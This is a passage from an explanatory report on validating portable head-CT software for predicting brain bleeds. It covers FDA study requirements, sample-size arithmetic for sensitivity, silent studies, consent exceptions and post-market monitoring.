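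Transfer advice is harder to classify. CT at the receiving hospital would confirm or correct a high result, but a helicopter flight has its own risks, and a medic might rely on a low result despite the instructions. The company presents its reasoning to the ethics committee (in US law, the institutional review board). FDA's *Significant Risk and Nonsignificant Risk Medical Device Studies* (2006) advises both on the decision, and the agency can require an application even if they think none is necessary.

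### Paired hospital and portable scans

Researchers would scan the same patients on the portable machine and on a hospital scanner, in random order and as close together as possible, because a bleed can grow between scans. They would run the software on both scans and compare the predicted risks, because images that look alike can still give different strains, and visible differences between images may not change the advice. A second portable scan of some patients would show how much the result varies on the same machine.

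Radiologists should also check the portable images for bleeds that the reconstruction had hidden or invented.

The company could set limits of 5% for patients whose advice depends on the scanner and 10% for portable scans that the software cannot use. In ordinary practice, HeartFlow could not use close to 10% of scans, even though these were hospital CT scans of a much larger structure than a thin layer of blood. If the results exceed either limit, the company should improve the scanner or the software before enrolling thousands of people. The law does not specifically require any of this, but the FDA would probably ask how the company knew that a model developed on hospital scans worked on portable ones.

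### How many injured patients a study needs

The software would then have to predict patients' actual outcomes. FDA's *Design Considerations for Pivotal Clinical Investigations for Medical Devices* (2013) describes a pivotal study as the definitive study of a device's safety and effectiveness for its intended use. For this product, the pivotal study would probably be a large accuracy study of the finished software. Every patient would have a CT scan and several weeks of follow-up, and the people judging the outcomes would not know the software's predictions.

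The number of injured patients determines how precisely such a study can measure sensitivity. Dubucs and colleagues derived two checklists, PIWI 1 and PIWI 2, for deciding which older people need a CT scan after a fall. Their 1,620 patients included 72 with a significant bleed, and both checklists flagged all 72, for an observed sensitivity of 100%. A checklist with a slightly lower true sensitivity could have flagged all 72 by chance.

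If the true sensitivity is *p*, the chance of catching all *n* injuries is *pⁿ*. The lower end of the usual 95% confidence interval is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 2.5%:

p = 0.025^(1/72) = 0.950

The data are therefore compatible with a sensitivity as low as 95%. To raise the lower limit to 99%, the study would need *n* = ln 0.025 / ln 0.99, or 368 bleeds with none missed. These are the requirements for several possible results:

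| Injured patients | Missed | Lower limit for sensitivity | Total patients, at the same injury rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 | 0 | 95% | 1,620 |
| 100 | 20 | 71% | 2,250 |
| 368 | 0 | 99% | 8,280 |
| 555 | 1 | 99% | about 12,500 |

The second row might be enough for transfer advice, if the software found injuries that clinicians would otherwise have missed. Ruling out the need for CT would take something like the last two rows. A larger study that allows for a miss would be safer than one of exactly 368 injuries, because software with a true sensitivity of 99.5% would have only a 16% chance of catching all 368.

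No law sets the limit at 99%, and it may be too strict. Regulators accept the blood test as an aid to CT decisions, although its sensitivity is below 99%. But none of the patients it missed in the study by Puccio and colleagues needed surgery, and a new product would have to match that. Surgery is much rarer than bleeding. Only five of the 1,620 patients in the PIWI study needed it, so collecting 368 surgical cases would take about 119,000 patients.

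PIWI is useful for this calculation, but nobody has externally validated it. The researchers chose the smallest set of signs that gave 100% sensitivity, so the perfect score on those same patients is partly a result of that choice, and the confidence interval does not account for this. The study also left out people whom doctors had decided not to scan. In an external test by Kudu and colleagues, a comparable checklist, the Falls Decision Rule, caught 48 of 49 bleeds.

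These checklists are also an alternative to the scanner. PIWI 1, which uses only questions and an examination, would have spared 42% of the patients a CT scan. If that result holds elsewhere, a scanner with a biomechanical model would have to spare more people a CT scan, or miss fewer injuries, to be worth buying.

For transfer advice, the company should stop if, at the same false-alarm rate, the software finds no more injuries than the signs, blood test and scan reading do. For ruling out CT, a study planned around 555 injuries should end at the second miss, because the lower confidence limit for sensitivity could then no longer reach 99%.

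### The silent prospective study

The company is unlikely to find thousands of portable scans with matching impact descriptions in an archive. It could test the predictor for transfer decisions on a research group of about 2,250 patients, and use a silent study to collect the larger number needed to test it for ruling out CT.

A silent study would also test whether the inputs are reliable. Ordinary nurses and medics would describe the impact before anyone knew the CT result, and for some patients two of them would do so independently. Dubucs and colleagues did this with 69 patients. Agreement between doctors was 0.88 (1 is perfect) on where the head had hit but only 0.41 on whether the patient had forgotten the fall, so a simulation that depended on the patient's memory would have unreliable input.

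*Clinical AI Beyond Development* cites a 2026 review that found no formal guidance for silent evaluation of AI in healthcare, so the company would have to set its own standards. It could stop if fewer than 90% of eligible patients got a usable result within 15 minutes, or if the injury rate among patients with a predicted risk of about 10% was clearly above 20%. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* also calls for stress-testing the AI at this stage with difficult inputs, such as images distorted by metal.

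Studies with hidden results still need ethics review. According to the same guide, they usually qualify for a faster review, but the committee must formally decide whether the software is a medical device. Asking every patient for consent could exclude the most confused patients. Under FDA's *Institutional Review Board Waiver or Alteration of Informed Consent* (2023), the committee can waive consent if the study poses no more than minimal risk and includes appropriate safeguards. eCFR's *Exception from informed consent requirements for minimal risk clinical investigations* also requires that the study be impracticable without the waiver. Running software on existing scans could meet these conditions, but an extra scan that delayed treatment probably could not.

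### Use by clinicians

The company could first test medics for automation bias on recorded cases in which some of the advice is deliberately wrong. It would then begin live use on a small scale, with a senior doctor reviewing every decision to keep a patient at the clinic.

The FDA would probably require proof that users understand the output, as it does for sepsis software. It is also good practice to measure whether they make better decisions. Development of the transfer advice should stop if medics who see low results keep more injured patients at the clinic than medics without the software do. Using the software to rule out CT would be harmless but have no benefit if doctors still scanned nearly everyone with a low result.

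### A trial of patient outcomes and emergency consent

*AI as an intervention* argues that developers should treat AI as an intervention and judge it by whether patients do better. To test transfer advice this way, researchers could switch the software on at randomly chosen clinics and measure the time from injury to specialist care, the number of injured patients kept at the clinic, and the number of unnecessary transfers. The FDA has not required such a trial for the comparable device types described earlier, so running one would probably go beyond the company's legal obligations.

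A trial that used deaths to show that omitting CT is safe would need about 32,000 patients in each group. This assumes the death rate in the PIWI study, where 10 of 1,620 patients (0.6%) died of their brain injury within a week. A trial of that size would have a 90% chance of ruling out an increase of 0.2 percentage points. Missed injuries within 42 days are a more practical outcome. The trial should stop if these become clearly more common with the software, or if an interim analysis shows that doctors are not ordering fewer scans.

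For patients who cannot consent to research, US law has what FDA's *Protection of Human Subjects; Informed Consent* (1996) calls a "narrow exception" for emergencies. The conditions are in eCFR's *Exception from informed consent requirements for emergency research*, or 21 CFR 50.24. An ethics committee must find all of the following:

- The patients' lives are in danger, existing treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory, and the research is needed to find out what works.
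- The patients cannot consent, there is no time to ask a legal representative before the intervention, and researchers cannot identify likely participants in advance.
- Taking part could directly benefit the patients, and the risks are reasonable.
- Researchers could not practicably do the study without the exception.

The researchers must consult the communities where the study will take place, publish their plans beforehand, and publish their results afterwards. An independent committee must monitor the data. The researchers must commit to trying to reach the patient's representative while there is still time to treat the patient and, if they can't reach one, to giving a family member the chance to object. They must also tell the patient or family about the study as soon as they can. The company must submit a separate application to the FDA and wait for written authorization, even if the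 agency has already approved another study of the same device.

Most studies of this product would not qualify for the exception. People with a coma score of 13 to 15 can often talk, and few are in mortal danger. A silent study offers no direct benefit, since nobody acts on the results. In a hospital trial of omitting CT, it would be very hard to argue that CT is unsatisfactory. The exception better fits unconscious patients at remote clinics without CT, for whom a high result could bring a helicopter sooner. The company would then need a wider intended use and accuracy data from unconscious patients, since the earlier studies would not have included any.

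### Monitoring after release

Once the product is on sale, the company must report deaths and serious injuries that the product may have caused or contributed to. The FDA could also use special controls to require continued monitoring of accuracy, as it did for sepsis software. The company should also track results separately for each scanner model and software version, because an update to the image reconstruction could change the predictions even if the biomechanical model stays the same.

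Missed injuries are hard to count, because a patient sent home with a low result may collapse a week later and go to another hospital. Kudu and colleagues could follow everyone through Türkiye's national health records. An American company would have to contact patients or link records from several hospitals. Without such follow-up, a low number of reported misses would be very weak evidence that few injuries were missed.

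The company should decide in advance when to withdraw the product. If it advertised 99% sensitivity and that figure were correct, the chance of four or more misses among the first 100 injuries would be less than 2%. Four misses would therefore be a reasonable point to suspend the product's use for ruling out CT while the company investigates.

### The cost of waiting

The larger study is worth waiting for, even though a programme this long could keep a useful product from patients for years. If the product is used to rule out CT, delay mainly means unnecessary scans and lost time. Patients in the PIWI study waited a median of 157 minutes between arrival and CT. Among 10,000 patients, 440 of them with bleeds, software with the same specificity as PIWI 1 would spare about 4,200 people a scan. At 95% sensitivity it would miss 22 bleeds, or one for every 190 scans avoided. At 99% it would miss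 about four, or one for every 950. Most of the missed bleeds would not need surgery, but a few could be fatal, and these patients are already in a building with a CT scanner.

Delay can do more harm at a clinic without CT. Suppose staff at such clinics already transfer 350 of the 440 patients with bleeds promptly, and the software would flag half of the other 90. Each year of delay would leave 45 people without an earlier transfer. But with a specificity of 80%, the software would also flag about 1,900 people without a significant bleed, and many of them would make an unnecessary long journey. Whether that is acceptable depends on the distance, the weather and whether other patients need the helicopter.

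If the software passed the silent study and the tests with clinicians, there would be a good case for releasing it for transfer advice while the outcome trial continued. The company could start with the most remote clinics, where an earlier warning saves the most time, and keep the CT use off until the trial finished.
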